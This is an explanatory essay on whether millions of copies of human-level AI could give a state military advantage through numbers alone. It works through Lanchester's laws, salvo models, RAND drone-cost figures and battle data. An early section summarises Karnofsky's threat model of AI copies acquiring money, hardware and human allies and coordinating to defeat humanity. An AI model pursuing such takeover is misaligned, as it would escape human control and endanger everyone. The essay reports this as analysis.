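# Could mass deployment of human-level AI give a state military advantage without better AI?

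## The claim that numbers alone could decide, and the terms it uses

Modern armed forces employ many people to do mental work, such as reading satellite images, breaking into or defending computer networks, writing plans, and flying drones from a screen. Human-level AI, meaning AI that does a given kind of mental work about as well as a competent human professional and no better, could take over much of this work. Copying software costs almost nothing, so a state with one such system could run as many copies as its computing hardware allows. A government that employs thousands of analysts might then have the equivalent of millions.

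The claim is that a state could gain a military advantage from the number of its AI workers alone. In a thought experiment that isolates this claim, every AI worker stays as good as a competent human while the number of workers grows from thousands to millions. The question is whether the state could now win wars it would have lost, or attack rivals who could previously deter it. AI workers are counted by output, and one worker is the amount of running AI that does one human's working day of a given task. The claim fails if the advantage appears only when the workers are cleverer than people, even if AI helps the state in other ways.

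Most predictions of military dominance through AI depend on AI that is better than humans, rather than on numbers alone. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) warn that superintelligence, AI vastly better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks, could rupture the balance of power. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, also argues in *The Free World Must Prevail*, part of his essay series Situational Awareness, that whoever leads on superintelligence will have a decisive military advantage. Perry World House's *International Security and Artificial General Intelligence* lists "wonder weapons" from this literature, such as a cyberattack that disarms an enemy completely, which also presuppose an AI that outperforms people.

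### Karnofsky's hundreds of millions, Amodei's country of geniuses

The argument from numbers comes mainly from a debate about a different danger, AI systems turning on their makers. In *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, a Cold Takes essay, Holden Karnofsky (2022) set superintelligence aside and assumed an AI that could do anything a human can do working remotely from a computer. Because training such a system takes far more computing power than running it, he roughly estimated that the developer could use the training hardware to run several hundred million copies for about a year each. That would be more than 100 times the active and reserve personnel of the US armed forces, and 5 to 10 percent of the world's working-age population. The copies could then earn money, rent more hardware and research ways to run still more copies. Karnofsky compared the result to a second planet of skilled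 humans, about as populous as Earth and growing fast, trying to bring down civilization over the Internet.

His scenario sets AIs against humanity, not one state against another. He considers the objection that many companies and governments would have AI, so none could overpower the rest. He calls this reasonable against many stories about new military technology, but answers that it fails if AIs everywhere coordinate against humans. That answer doesn't apply to two rival states, because each side's AIs work for that side. The AI copies in his scenario also recruit human allies, amass wealth and develop advanced weapons, so part of their eventual advantage comes from better technology rather than numbers. He also sets a high standard for "human-level", suggesting that each copy might match unusually well-paid people such as scientists and quantitative traders.

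*Analysing a 2036 Takeover Scenario*, a reply by a self-described non-specialist, finds Karnofsky's conclusion plausible but does not think it depends on having hundreds of millions of AIs. One problem it raises is management. If a commodity trading firm suddenly received a million new staff, someone would have to write their job descriptions and build a hierarchy over them. A million drones watching a city might be fairly easy to run, but even a thousand office workers must be carefully organized to do tasks in the right order and stay out of one another's way. Turning designs into products also takes rounds of manufacture and testing, and the reply gives the first developer a monopoly of only six months to two years. It concedes that scientific research may split into independent pieces and that more powerful AIs could supervise the rest, although a supervisor abler than human managers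 would be an improvement in AI quality. The critique rests on analogy and intuition, but its point about organization is the right objection to any argument that assumes output will rise with the number of workers.

The best-known image of AI in the millions is Dario Amodei's "country of geniuses in a datacenter", a model that its owner can run as millions of instances, working separately or together. In *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026), Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, asks the reader to picture 50 million such geniuses appearing around 2027. He fears that a state that owned them could defeat any rival without equivalent AI, perhaps even one with nuclear weapons.

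Numbers are only one part of Amodei's scenario. Each copy is also smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields and works at roughly 10 to 100 times human speed. He compares the resulting war to one between humans and mice, which is a comparison of ability. Several of his worries about nuclear deterrence also depend on ability, such as the worry that AI could devise new ways to find submarines. He does not argue in the essay that a few million competent office workers, without that genius and speed, would be enough.

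### Quantity and quality in military thought

Long before AI, soldiers and scholars argued about how much numbers matter. Quantity, or mass, is the number of units or workers a side can put to use, and quality is how effective each of them is. A division stuck behind a broken bridge therefore adds nothing to quantity, and neither does an analyst with no data to read. A Hoover Institution essay recounts that Clausewitz advised being strong first in general and then at the decisive point, and US doctrine defines mass as the concentration of effects at the right place and time. On that view, a larger total helps only if the commander can direct it.

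*Quality, Quantity and Mr. Miyagi* (The Diplomat, 2012) links the saying that quantity has a quality all its own to the Soviet admiral Sergei Gorshkov. The saying sums up the Soviet side of the Cold War, when Soviet forces in Europe outnumbered those of the West. *Stealth and Scale* (Horowitz and Schwartz, 2024) explains that the United States responded in the late 1970s and 1980s with the second offset strategy. It combined satellites and reconnaissance aircraft with bombers, submarines and guided munitions, so that American forces could hit Soviet formations deep behind the front before they reached the fighting. These systems were expensive and needed highly trained people, so the United States chose to accept a smaller force. The 1991 war against Iraq seemed to vindicate that choice, as the coalition routed a large and experienced army with fewer than 200 American deaths.

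The historical record is mixed. U.S. Naval Institute's *Bigger Fleets Win* counts only three cases in which smaller but technologically superior fleets won naval wars, including the Portuguese in the Indian Ocean between 1500 and 1580. In every other war, the larger fleet won or, where the fleets were equal, the side with the better strategy or admiral won. The article also notes that large fleets usually train more and belong to governments that take the sea seriously, so we can't tell from a count of winners how much fleet size alone mattered. In his 2004 book *Military Power*, summarized by The Dupuy Institute (2016), the political scientist Stephen Biddle sorted theories of victory into three groups, which credit numbers, technology or force employment, meaning the way an army uses what it has. Force employment is easy to overlook when discussing millions of AI workers.

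Michael Horowitz, a University of Pennsylvania political scientist and former Pentagon official, coined the term "precise mass" for large numbers of cheap weapons that are also accurate. Horowitz and Schwartz argue that commercial satellites, better manufacturing and growing autonomy have put precision strike within reach of fairly weak actors, including the Houthi movement in Yemen. The old trade-off between many crude weapons and a few advanced ones has therefore weakened. Shashank Joshi, in *The war in Ukraine shows how technology is changing the battlefield*, a report for The Economist, also concludes that mass still matters. Precise mass is a promising analogy for human-level AI, but numbers help only once each unit is good enough to do its job. Horowitz and Schwartz also expect submarines and stealthy aircraft to survive in this era, because an attacker cannot destroy what it cannot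 locate, however many precise weapons it has.

### Force balances and deterrence

A force balance is a comparison of what two sides' forces could achieve against each other in a given war. The same two states can have several balances at once, because the comparison depends on the kind of war. For example, a navy that could not land an army on a defended island might still be able to blockade it. An extra million AI workers could therefore shift one balance without changing another.

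Deterrence means dissuading an attack before it happens. Deterrence by denial makes the attack unlikely to succeed, as when a defender uses mines, missiles and coastal troops to persuade an invader that a landing would fail. It depends closely on the balance of forces, so a gradual shift in that balance gradually weakens or strengthens it. Deterrence by punishment threatens unacceptable retaliation, whether or not the attack succeeds. Among nuclear powers it rests on second-strike capability, the ability to retaliate with nuclear weapons after absorbing a nuclear attack. Missile submarines are the usual example, and Pruet, Makanju and colleagues (2026) point out in *AI and International Security*, a paper from OpenAI, that their value depends on how hard they are to detect. A country can lose most of its arsenal and keep this form of deterrence if the remainder could still do intolerable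 damage. An attacker who relies on numbers would therefore need near-complete success, and would have to be confident of it before attacking.

### Analysts, hackers and operators

Most of the work a state might give to mass AI labor is of three kinds. An analyst turns information into judgments and plans, for example by reading images and intercepted messages, estimating what an enemy intends, and comparing courses of action. A hacker looks for flaws in software, breaks into an opponent's networks and fixes weaknesses in its own side's. An operator controls a machine, such as a drone. On the podcast ChinaTalk, in *AGI and the Future of Warfare*, Joshi divides military AI slightly differently, into insight, autonomy and decision support. Insight and decision support together make up the analyst's work, and autonomy covers the operator's.

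Each role has a different limit. Drone operators need drones, so drone production limits the number of useful operators however much computing power a state has. Analysts need collected intelligence, and ten thousand of them studying the same satellite photograph may find nothing that the first hundred missed. Hackers need software with undiscovered flaws and a route into the target. Evidence that mass helps in one role is therefore weak evidence that it helps in the others.

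In all three roles, number is hard to separate from speed, stamina and skill. Suppose that breaking into a network takes a competent human 100 hours, in steps that must be done in order. Fifty human-speed workers, each attacking a different network, would finish all fifty at hour 100. One copy running at fifty times human speed would finish a network every two hours, and so would also finish fifty by hour 100. But if the defender changes the networks every 24 hours, the copy will have broken into twelve before the first change and the workers into none. Adding more workers of the same speed would not help. Counting one of Amodei's copies as 10 to 100 people is therefore fair for total output but badly wrong for work with a deadline.

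Round-the-clock work is closer to plain quantity. A week has 168 hours and a human working week about 40, so a copy that works at human pace without stopping does the work of about four people. A state could get the same hours by hiring four shifts. The copy also has some advantage in quality, because human shifts tire and lose information at each handover. On ChinaTalk, Horowitz described what some people expect of advanced AI as "10,000 Einsteins who don't get tired", which combines number, brilliance and stamina.

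Perfect copying causes the most confusion. Ukrainian drone pilots told Joshi that elite crews hit their targets up to 70 or 75 percent of the time and average ones perhaps 15 to 20 percent. No army can staff itself only with elite pilots, but a state that had an AI equal to one could put it in every drone. Its force would hit about four times as often as a force of average humans, even though no copy would be better than an elite human pilot. Copying also spreads weaknesses, because identical workers tend to make mistakes on the same cases (correlated errors), and adding more workers does not cancel these out.

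A workable rule is to count an advantage as quantity if the state could also have gained it by employing a larger number of competent people, and as quality otherwise. Under this rule, longer working hours are mostly quantity, while speed on sequential tasks and the spread of elite skill through a whole force are quality.

### How many, what each adds, and what the opponent does

The number of AI workers a state can run depends on its inference compute (the computing power used to run trained AI models) and on how much of it each task uses. Karnofsky notes that the same hardware could run fewer copies of a larger model or more copies of a smaller one, so a state with a fixed stock of chips can choose between more workers and better ones.

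The value of each extra worker is harder to establish. Attrition models, which *Drones and the Changing Character of War* applies to drone combat, use a formula to relate numbers to fighting strength, but nobody has an equally simple formula for what the thousandth analyst adds to work on a problem. The amount of output is a poor measure of that value. Pruet and colleagues estimate that the United States has more than five million AI processors, which can produce in a day several times the text of all the books ever written. They judge that this output does not yet change the foundations of national power, either because the models are not capable enough or because nobody has found the right way to use them. Horowitz adds on ChinaTalk that a breakthrough in a company's laboratory is a long way from adoption by a government, and that old budgeting systems and bureaucracy could hold the United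 States back even if its firms lead.

The opponent may also deploy its own AI workers, repair its networks, disperse its forces or rely more on nuclear threats. Amodei holds that a defender would need a "comparably smart and numerous" AI force, which implies that a rival with one could resist. If two states with similar stocks of hardware both multiply their workers a thousandfold, the ratio between them stays the same. The force balance then shifts only if the additional workers help attackers and defenders unequally, or if one side learns to use them sooner.

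## What attrition models say about numbers and quality

Attrition models are equations for how fast two forces destroy each other. The best known come from Frederick Lanchester, a British engineer who set them out in a 1916 book, and Mikhail Osipov, who worked out similar mathematics in Russia at about the same time. Lanchester wanted to know what a commander gains by concentrating forces, and he found that the answer depends on how the two sides fight. Numbers matter much more than quality in some kinds of fighting, while the two matter equally in others. People who argue that masses of cheap AI-run weapons will beat a few excellent ones tend to use the equation that favors numbers, so the strength of their argument depends on how well that equation fits the battle.

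### The square law

Suppose one side has *A* units and the other has *B*. Each unit on side A destroys *a* enemy units per hour, and each unit on side B destroys *b*, so *a* and *b* measure quality. If every unit always has a target to shoot at, the two forces shrink at these rates:

dA/dt = −bB

dB/dt = −aA

Here dA/dt is the rate at which *A* changes over time. Side A's losses depend only on how many B units are shooting and how good they are. Dividing the equation for A by the equation for B removes time and leaves dA/dB = bB/aA, or aA dA = bB dB. Integrating both sides from the start of the battle to any later moment gives:

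a(A₀² − A²) = b(B₀² − B²)

In this model, aA² − bB² stays constant throughout the battle. If it is positive, B reaches zero first, and side A wins with √(A₀² − (b/a)B₀²) units left, where A₀ and B₀ are the starting numbers. Fighting strength is therefore quality times the square of the number of units. A force that faces three times its own number needs units nine times as good to draw.

Numbers count twice because a force that doubles in size fires twice as many shots and also spreads the enemy's fire over twice as many targets. Better guns improve only the shooting. For example, a force with 1,000 rifles would draw with a force of 200 machine guns that each have 25 times the firepower of a rifle, even though the machine guns have five times the total firepower. Each machine gun takes fire from five rifles, while each rifle takes fire from a fifth of a machine gun, which is also five rifles'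 worth. Both sides therefore lose the same share of their force every minute. The formula gives the same result, since 25 × 200² and 1 × 1,000² both equal one million.

This result holds only if all the units on a side are alike and within range of the enemy. Each must also find a live target at once, without wasting shots on one that a neighbor has already hit, and neither side can receive reinforcements. Joshua Epstein, who builds mathematical models of war, objected that the armies in Lanchester's model never retreat or give up ground to gain time, and that extra units never get in one another's way. Leaving out crowding makes a large difference when the numbers are large. Under the square law, the thousandth tank adds 1,999 times as much strength as the first, even in a narrow valley. *Drones and the Changing Character of War* points out that, in practice, concentrating forces stops helping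 once there is no room for another unit to move and fire.

### The linear law

Now suppose that neither side can see the other, and each fires shells into the area where it believes the enemy to be. The number of hits depends on how many guns are firing and on how many targets the area contains, so both numbers appear in both equations:

dA/dt = −bAB

dB/dt = −aAB

Dividing as before gives dA/dB = b/a, and integrating gives a(A₀ − A) = b(B₀ − B). Fighting strength is now quality times the number of units, not the number squared. A force that doubles in size still fires twice as many shells, but it also puts twice as many units in the way of the enemy's shells, so its size no longer protects it.

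The same law applies when soldiers fight one-on-one. If two armies meet in a narrow pass, the number of pairs fighting can't exceed the number of soldiers in the smaller army, and the rest of the larger army has to wait. Each side's losses depend on the number of pairs fighting, so the ratio of losses is again b/a, however many soldiers are waiting.

The linear law also applies when targets are hard to find. A shooter who has to search finds targets half as often once half of them are gone, so the equations are the same as for shelling an area. Hiding can therefore move a battle from the square law to the linear law with the same weapons. A commander with many mediocre units should look for open ground, daylight and close range, where all of them can aim, while one with a few excellent units should prefer cover, distance and narrow approaches.

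An ambush combines the two laws. Seymour Deitchman modeled one in 1962, with hidden attackers who aim at a visible column while the column fires back blindly. If A₀ ambushers face B₀ soldiers, the ambushers win when 2aA₀ is greater than bB₀², where a is the rate at which each ambusher hits soldiers and b is the rate at which each soldier hits any given ambusher. Suppose ten ambushers face a hundred soldiers, and being hidden makes a a thousand times as large as b. Then 2 × 1,000 × 10 = 20,000, which is greater than 100² = 10,000. The ten destroy the hundred and have five left, even though the formula squares the column's numbers.

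### RAND's case for cheap aircraft

*How Artificial Intelligence Could Reshape Four Essential Competitions in Future Warfare* (Burdette et al., 2026), a RAND Corporation report, argues that AI could shift the balance between quality and quantity towards quantity. One of its examples is the Me 262, a German jet fighter, in 1945. According to ScienceBlog's *The Next War Will Be Won by Whoever Has the Most Expendable*, the report gives the jet an advantage in lethality of about 9 to 1 over the propeller-driven American P-51D Mustang. Under the square law, the Americans could offset this with three times as many aircraft, because three is the square root of nine, and could win with slightly more. The report also suggests that 9 to 1 is probably about as large an advantage as anyone can achieve against a sophisticated opponent. If that is right, a sophisticated force a little over three times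 the size of its opponent should almost always win.

The difficulty has always been paying for the larger force, which the report expects AI to make cheaper. An autonomous aircraft needs no cockpit, ejection seat or life support. It also has no pilots who must fly regularly to stay in practice, so an air force could store it for years, like a missile, and test it occasionally. The report estimates that a J-20, China's crewed stealth fighter, would cost 4.7 times as much as a robotic fighter similar to the XQ-58 Valkyrie, an experimental American drone.

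None of these savings requires an AI that flies better than a competent human. A state with enough remote pilots and unjammable radio links could build much the same force. The gain therefore comes from having more aircraft, and the number of aircraft still limits how many AI pilots are useful.

ScienceBlog illustrates the argument with 300 superior fighters against 950 cheaper drones, at a quality ratio of 9. Under the square law, the fighters have a strength of 9 × 300², or 810,000, and the drones have a strength of 950², or 902,500. The drones win with √(902,500 − 810,000), or about 304, left, and lose 646. At RAND's price ratio, the lost drones cost about as much as 137 of the superior fighters, while the enemy loses all 300. If the cheaper aircraft had pilots, an air force could hardly accept 646 pilot deaths in one victory, so removing the pilot makes these losses easier to accept as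 well as lowering the purchase price.

According to ScienceBlog, the swarm wins "every time", but small changes to the example reverse the result.

| Conditions | Winner | Aircraft left |
|---|---|---|
| Square law, quality ratio 9 | Cheap drones | 304 of 950 |
| Square law, quality ratio 11 | Superior fighters | 89 of 300 |
| Square law, quality ratio 9, drones arrive in two equal waves | Superior fighters | 200 of 300 |
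| Linear law, quality ratio 9 | Superior fighters | 194 of 300 |

Under the square law, splitting the 950 drones into two equal waves halves their combined strength, from 950², or 902,500, to 2 × 475², or 451,250. Under the linear law, the 300 fighters have a strength of 9 × 300, or 2,700, and the drones have a strength of 950. The fighters then have 1,750 units of strength left, or about 194 aircraft.

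ScienceBlog also describes the superior fighter as capable of killing nine enemies for every fighter lost. If that ratio held however many enemies the fighters faced, the linear law would apply and the 300 fighters would win. Under the square law, the ratio is 9 to 1 only when the two sides are equal in number. With 300 fighters against 950 drones, the fighters begin by destroying about 2.8 drones for each aircraft they lose, and the ratio gets worse as the battle goes on. A kill ratio from a past war therefore measures quality only if we also know how many aircraft fought on each side and whether they could concentrate their fire.

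### When cheap units win at equal cost

If two sides spend the same amount, and one buys units that cost *k* times as much as the other's and are *q* times as good, then its *N* units face *kN* cheaper ones. Under the square law, their strengths are *qN*² and *k*²*N*², so the side with cheaper units wins if *k* is greater than the square root of *q*. Under the linear law, the strengths are *qN* and *kN*, so that side wins only if *k* is greater than *q*.

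With RAND's figures, the side with cheaper fighters wins easily under this rule, since 4.7 is well above 3. A state could buy 470 robotic fighters for the price of 100 superior ones. If the superior fighters were nine times as good, the robotic ones would win under the square law with about 362 left. Only 300 robotic fighters would be needed for a draw, at 64 percent of the enemy's spending, so the larger force could cost less than the smaller one. Under the linear law, however, the 100 superior fighters would beat the 470 robotic ones and have about 48 left.

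RAND's two ratios also come from different pairs of aircraft. The 9 to 1 ratio compares two crewed fighters from 1945, while the 4.7 ratio compares the prices of a drone and a modern stealth jet. They do not show how a Valkyrie-like drone would fare against a J-20, which is much larger and faster. At a price ratio of 4.7, drones win at equal total cost if the J-20 is less than about 22 times as good as a drone under the square law, or less than 4.7 times as good under the linear law. The first condition seems fairly easy to meet and the second quite hard, but the 1945 ratio does not show whether either is met.

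The suggested ceiling of 9 to 1 may also be too low. The Strategist's *Geek of the week*, which discusses an earlier RAND study of an air war over Taiwan, mentions a 27 to 1 advantage over Chinese aircraft. If we read that as a quality ratio, China would need more than 5.2 times as many aircraft, so a price ratio of 4.7 would no longer be enough. The article still predicts that numbers will matter most, because China would only need to come close enough to American quality for its numbers to decide the battle. It recommends comparing the cost of better aircraft with the cost of more aircraft. Doubling a unit's quality is worthwhile only if it raises the price by less than about 41 percent under the square law, or less than 100 percent under the linear law.

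American prices give a closer result than RAND's. Shephard Media's *Focus on economy over capability highlights the cost imperative for CCA success* reports that Frank Kendall, as secretary of the US Air Force, wanted the drones that will fly alongside crewed fighters to cost around $25 million each. ScienceBlog puts an F-35 at about $80 million, or 3.2 times as much. Under the square law, an F-35 would have to be about ten times as good as the drone to justify its price. But both aircraft also need missiles, spare parts and ground crews, and a cheaper airframe matters less if these cost the same for each. If they added $20 million per aircraft, the totals would be $100 million and $45 million, and the F-35 would need to be only about five times as good.

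RAND's conclusion is more cautious than ScienceBlog's account of it. According to the key findings reprinted by Homeland Security News Wire, cheap uncrewed systems could gain a growing cost advantage "for some applications", while the most advanced systems keep important roles. RAND also expects AI-run deception to help forces hide from AI-run sensors. This somewhat weakens the argument for numbers, because attrition is closer to the linear law when shooters must search for real targets among decoys. Horwood, MacKay and Price conclude from the records of several air campaigns that air combat may not follow the square law.

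### Missiles and the first shot

Lanchester's equations describe continuous fire, in which thousands of bullets or shells wear the enemy down gradually. Wayne Hughes, a US Navy captain and researcher, saw that missile combat works differently. Ships launch missiles in volleys, the defenders shoot some of them down, and the rest do their damage all at once. *Drones and the Changing Character of War* recounts that Hughes set out to show that a navy should buy fewer, more capable ships, but his equations led him to the opposite conclusion.

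In the simplest version of his salvo model, the ships on both sides are alike. Each fires *f* accurate missiles, intercepts *i* incoming ones, and sinks after *h* hits. One volley from each side then causes these losses:

B ships lost = (fA − iB) / h

A ships lost = (fB − iA) / h

Losses cannot fall below zero or exceed the size of the fleet. In the general version, each side has its own values of *f*, *i* and *h*. The model subtracts the number of missiles the defenders can intercept from the incoming volley, a step with no equivalent in Lanchester's laws. A volley smaller than the defenders' total capacity to intercept therefore does no damage, and every accurate missile above that capacity gets through.

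Suppose each ship fires six missiles, intercepts one incoming missile and sinks after two hits. Five ships find a fleet of ten and fire before the ten have located them. The ten ships intercept ten of the 30 missiles, and the other 20 sink all ten ships before they can fire back, so the smaller fleet loses nothing. Under the square law, ten ships would have beaten five equal ships with nearly nine left.

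If the ten ships had fired first, they would have launched 60 missiles, and the five ships could have intercepted only five of them. The other 55 would have got through, when ten were enough to sink the five ships. If both fleets had fired at the same time, all fifteen ships would have sunk. When weapons are this powerful compared with the defenses, the result depends on which fleet finds the other first, and the five extra ships do not help. This is why Hughes's advice is to "fire effectively first".

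A first strike that is slightly too small can be disastrous for the attacker. If four ships attacked the same ten, they would fire 24 missiles and lose ten to interception, and the remaining 14 would sink seven ships. The three survivors would then fire 18 missiles. The attackers could intercept four, leaving 14 to get through, and eight hits would be enough to sink all four ships. Poor scouting has a similar effect. If the five ships knew the enemy's position so roughly that only four of every six missiles were well aimed, they would sink five of the ten, and the other five would then sink all five attackers.

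Numbers therefore still matter in the salvo model. A fleet needs enough ships to overwhelm the defense in one volley, and in this example five is just enough. Numbers matter more when both sides fire together and neither can sink the other's whole fleet in one volley. A fleet outnumbered two to one then loses the same share of its ships as the enemy if each of its ships fires twice as many missiles as an enemy ship, intercepts twice as many and survives twice as many hits. If its only advantage is firing more missiles, each ship must fire four times as many. A larger fleet can also spread out, so that an enemy who finds some of its ships does not find them all. Hughes argued against fleets of a few powerful ships partly because a weaker but more dispersed fleet could destroy them with an unanswered first volley.

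Scouting is also where mental work affects these models most directly. Someone has to spot the enemy ships in a satellite image, distinguish them from merchant vessels, and report their position before they move. If a shortage of analysts delays this work, more AI workers could let a fleet fire first when it would otherwise be destroyed. They could not do so if the delay comes from waiting for the next satellite to pass overhead.

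### Which AI-run forces each model fits

Armed robots come closest to the square law when they shoot repeatedly at enemies they can see, as ground vehicles with guns might in open country, or drones that drop bombs and return for more. They must also divide targets well among themselves. If a thousand robots all shoot at the nearest tank, most of their fire is wasted and the extra robots add little. Robots that have to enter a tunnel one at a time, or search a forest for hidden soldiers, are closer to the linear law, and their quality matters as much as their number.

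One-way attack drones fit the salvo model better. Such a drone destroys itself when it attacks, so it behaves like a missile, and the defender tries to shoot it down or jam it before it arrives. *Drones and the Changing Character of War* treats the small drones used in Ukraine this way. The tank may be the more powerful weapon, but the paper calculates that one operator flying one drone at a time can attack an approaching tank six times before the tank is close enough to fire back.

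The article applies each model to a different part of the battlefield. Where both sides can find and strike each other from a distance, the salvo model applies and troops should spread out, because a concentrated force attracts a volley it cannot stop. Once one side has suppressed the other's drones and sensors, Lanchester's laws apply again, and that side should concentrate quickly to take its objective. A larger force may therefore be a disadvantage during the approach but an advantage during the assault.

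RAND's comparison of fighters spans two kinds of combat. The Me 262 and the P-51 fought mainly with guns, which suit Lanchester's equations reasonably well. A J-20 carries a small number of guided missiles, and a robotic opponent would probably do the same, so a battle between them would look more like an exchange of volleys. A force of 950 drones might still win by absorbing the enemy's missiles and having enough drones left to fire back. But its margin would depend on which side detected the other first, how many missiles each aircraft carried and how many decoys each side used, and a calculation with one number for quality leaves these out.

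Attrition models don't describe AI analysts, planners or hackers working in a data center, because the enemy's workers are not destroying them. In Lanchester's square law, half the benefit of numbers is protection, since a larger force spreads the enemy's fire more thinly. AI workers gain no such protection. Adding more of them only increases their total output, which grows at most in proportion to their number, and more slowly if they repeat each other's work or wait for the same information. The square law therefore doesn't imply that a state with a thousand times as many analysts would be a million times stronger.

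Their work can still improve the weapons that fight. If better target lists let each drone destroy twice as many vehicles a day, *a* doubles and so does the strength of the drone force, whereas doubling the number of drones would quadruple it under the square law. Hackers who shut down an enemy's radar could have a larger effect by turning an even exchange of missiles into an unanswered first volley. The models give the effect of either improvement in battle, but not the number of workers needed to produce it.

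An enemy could also attack the workers themselves by bombing the data center or cutting its power. The losses would still not follow Lanchester's laws, because the workers share a few buildings and power lines. One missile might stop a hundred thousand of them at once, and putting twice as many in the same building would double the loss.

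## How well the models match recorded battles and simulated swarms

To test Lanchester's equations on a real battle, an analyst needs both sides' strength and losses for each day, and few battles have such records. Pincombe, Pincombe and Pearce (2010), in *Putting the art before the force*, point out that if only the starting and final numbers survive, a single battle supports the square law and the linear law equally well. Osipov dealt with this problem by comparing many older battles, assuming that they differed only in the size of the forces. He kept the square law for small battles. For large ones, he proposed that fighting strength equals quality times the number of units to the power 3/2, so numbers count for less than under the square law.

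### A close fit at Iwo Jima

The best-known success is operations researcher J. H. Engel's 1954 test of the square law on the battle of Iwo Jima, the island that American marines took from Japan in February and March 1945. About 21,500 Japanese soldiers defended the island, and nearly all died. Engel added about 73,000 American troops to the model over the first six days, to match the landings, and chose the two quality values that best fit the battle. The resulting curve stayed close to the recorded American strength throughout.

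His values made each Japanese soldier about five times as effective as each American, which is plausible for men firing from bunkers and tunnels. But nobody knew that ratio before the landing. The Americans had 3.4 times as many troops, so under the square law they would lose if the ratio were above 3.4², or about 11.5, even if they all landed at once. A planner who guessed 12 would have predicted a Japanese victory from the same equation. The test also checks only American losses, because no daily count of Japanese losses exists.

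An analyst who fits an equation after a battle can adjust its values until the curve matches the record, and each extra adjustable value can only improve the fit. Hung, Yang and colleagues (2005), in *Fitting Lanchester's square law to the Ardennes Campaign*, set out to improve the fit by adding a tactical factor and a "shift time". To predict, the analyst would have to fix every value first, perhaps from the first week of a battle, and then check the equation against the second week. According to Pincombe and colleagues, Lanchester's equations have led to more than 700 theoretical developments in over ninety years, but nobody has validated them for a complex land battle.

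### The Ardennes and Kursk

Two databases now give daily figures for both sides of larger land battles. One covers the Ardennes campaign of December 1944 and January 1945, the last big German offensive in the west. The other covers Kursk, the huge tank battle of July 1943 between Germany and the Soviet Union. Bracken (1995), in *Lanchester models of the Ardennes campaign*, used a general equation that contains the older laws as special cases. Leaving out a factor for which side is attacking, side A's daily loss is:

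bBᵐAⁿ

Here *m* measures how much the number of shooters matters, and *n* how much the number of targets matters. If we write the same equation for side B, divide one equation by the other and integrate, we find that a side's fighting strength equals its quality times its number of units raised to the power 1 + *m* − *n*. The square law has *m* = 1 and *n* = 0, and the linear law has both equal to 1.

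A third possibility, the logarithmic law, has *m* = 0 and *n* = 1. Each side then loses a fixed share of its own force every day, however many enemies it faces. Doubling a force multiplies its strength by 2.8 under Osipov's law but doesn't improve the exchange of losses under the logarithmic law.

Bracken used days 2 to 11 of the Ardennes campaign and favored the linear law. Dean Hartley fitted all 32 days without the tactical factor and found a mixture of the logarithmic and linear laws. Fricker (1998), in *Attrition Models of the Ardennes Campaign*, also used the whole campaign, added air sorties, and concluded that neither the square law nor the linear law fits and that the logarithmic law does better. The result therefore depended on which days and forces the analyst included.

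Other researchers compared the laws by R², the share of the day-to-day variation in losses that a model accounts for. An R² of 1 means a perfect fit, and an R² of 0 means the model does no better than predicting the average loss every day. The Ardennes figures and the first Kursk row below come from Lucas and Turkes (2004), *Fitting Lanchester Equations to the Battles of Kursk and Ardennes*. The last two rows come from Lucas and Dinges (2004), *The effect of battle circumstances on fitting Lanchester equations to the Battle of Kursk*.

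| Data | Square law | Linear law | Logarithmic law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ardennes, soldiers only | below 0.1 | below 0.1 | below 0.1 |
| Ardennes, soldiers and weapons weighted together | about 0.3 | about 0.3 | about 0.3 |
| Kursk, either measure | about 0.1 | about 0.1 | about 0.1 |
| Kursk, only troops fighting that day | 0.29 | 0.62 | 0.54 |
| Kursk, split into four phases | about 0.8 | about 0.8 | about 0.8 |

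Counting only the troops who fought on a given day greatly improved the fit, but the square law still came last. Lucas and Dinges also separated the fighting into four phases, in which the Germans attacked prepared defenses, attacked hasty ones, defended against counterattacks and withdrew. All three laws then reached a fit of about 0.8, but so did a model that used only the average losses in each phase. The improvement therefore came from separating the kinds of fighting, and the choice of law hardly mattered.

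The Dupuy Institute's *The Use of the Two Campaign Data Bases* (2019) says of the tests of Lanchester's equations against both databases, "They failed." The institute built the Kursk database, but it also does its own validation work and so has a stake in the subject. The simple equations may have failed partly because they treat each kind of weapon separately. *Fitting Heterogeneous Lanchester Models on the Kursk Campaign* (2019) therefore attributes tank losses to enemy artillery as well as to enemy tanks.

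### Why larger forces lost more at Kursk

Pincombe and colleagues tested the laws differently, by comparing the ratio of Soviet to German losses with the ratio of Soviet to German troops for each day at Kursk. Under the square law, the loss ratio should have fallen on days when the Soviets had relatively more troops, and under the linear law it should have stayed constant. Instead it tended to rise, with a correlation of 0.70 between the two ratios, as only the logarithmic law predicts.

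Extra troops may still have helped. Commanders send more troops where they expect hard fighting, so large forces and heavy losses go together even if the extra troops reduce losses. Both sides do this, and their numbers at Kursk rose and fell together, which makes it hard to separate the effects of each side's numbers. Pincombe and colleagues doubt that this pattern of reinforcement alone could produce so clear a result, but they had at most fourteen days of data, so every correlation has a wide margin of error.

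They found that Soviet losses each day at Kursk had a correlation of 0.89 with the tonnage of German small-arms fire multiplied by the number of Soviet troops. This is close to what the linear law predicts, if we count German bullets instead of German soldiers. But from the fourth day onwards, the amount the Germans fired did not depend on how many soldiers they had in the battle. This contradicts the assumption in Lanchester's equations that twice as many soldiers fire twice as many shots.

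### Biddle on how armies use their forces

Troops did different things in different phases of Kursk, and Stephen Biddle thinks that what troops do explains more about battles than their numbers or technology. In *Military Power* he argues that by 1918 armies had learned to survive modern firepower through a set of methods he calls the modern system. Attackers spread out, advance in small groups from cover to cover, and fire to keep the defenders' heads down. Defenders arrange their positions in depth and hold back reserves for counterattacks. An army that uses these methods well offers few targets, so its enemy gains little from having more or better guns. As weapons improve, they do more damage to armies that use the methods badly, because those armies remain exposed.

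Part of his evidence is that national totals, such as population and the size of the armed forces, predict the winners of twentieth-century wars little better than a coin toss. He also studied single battles, including Operation Goodwood in July 1944, when British armored divisions with far more tanks and aircraft failed to break through a deep German defense in Normandy.

Biddle used a computer simulation of 73 Easting, a 1991 Gulf War battle in which American cavalry destroyed much of an Iraqi brigade almost without loss. Simulated American losses rose steeply if the Iraqis dug in properly and posted sentries, and also rose if the Americans had no thermal sights. On this account, the one-sided result depended on both Iraqi mistakes and American technology.

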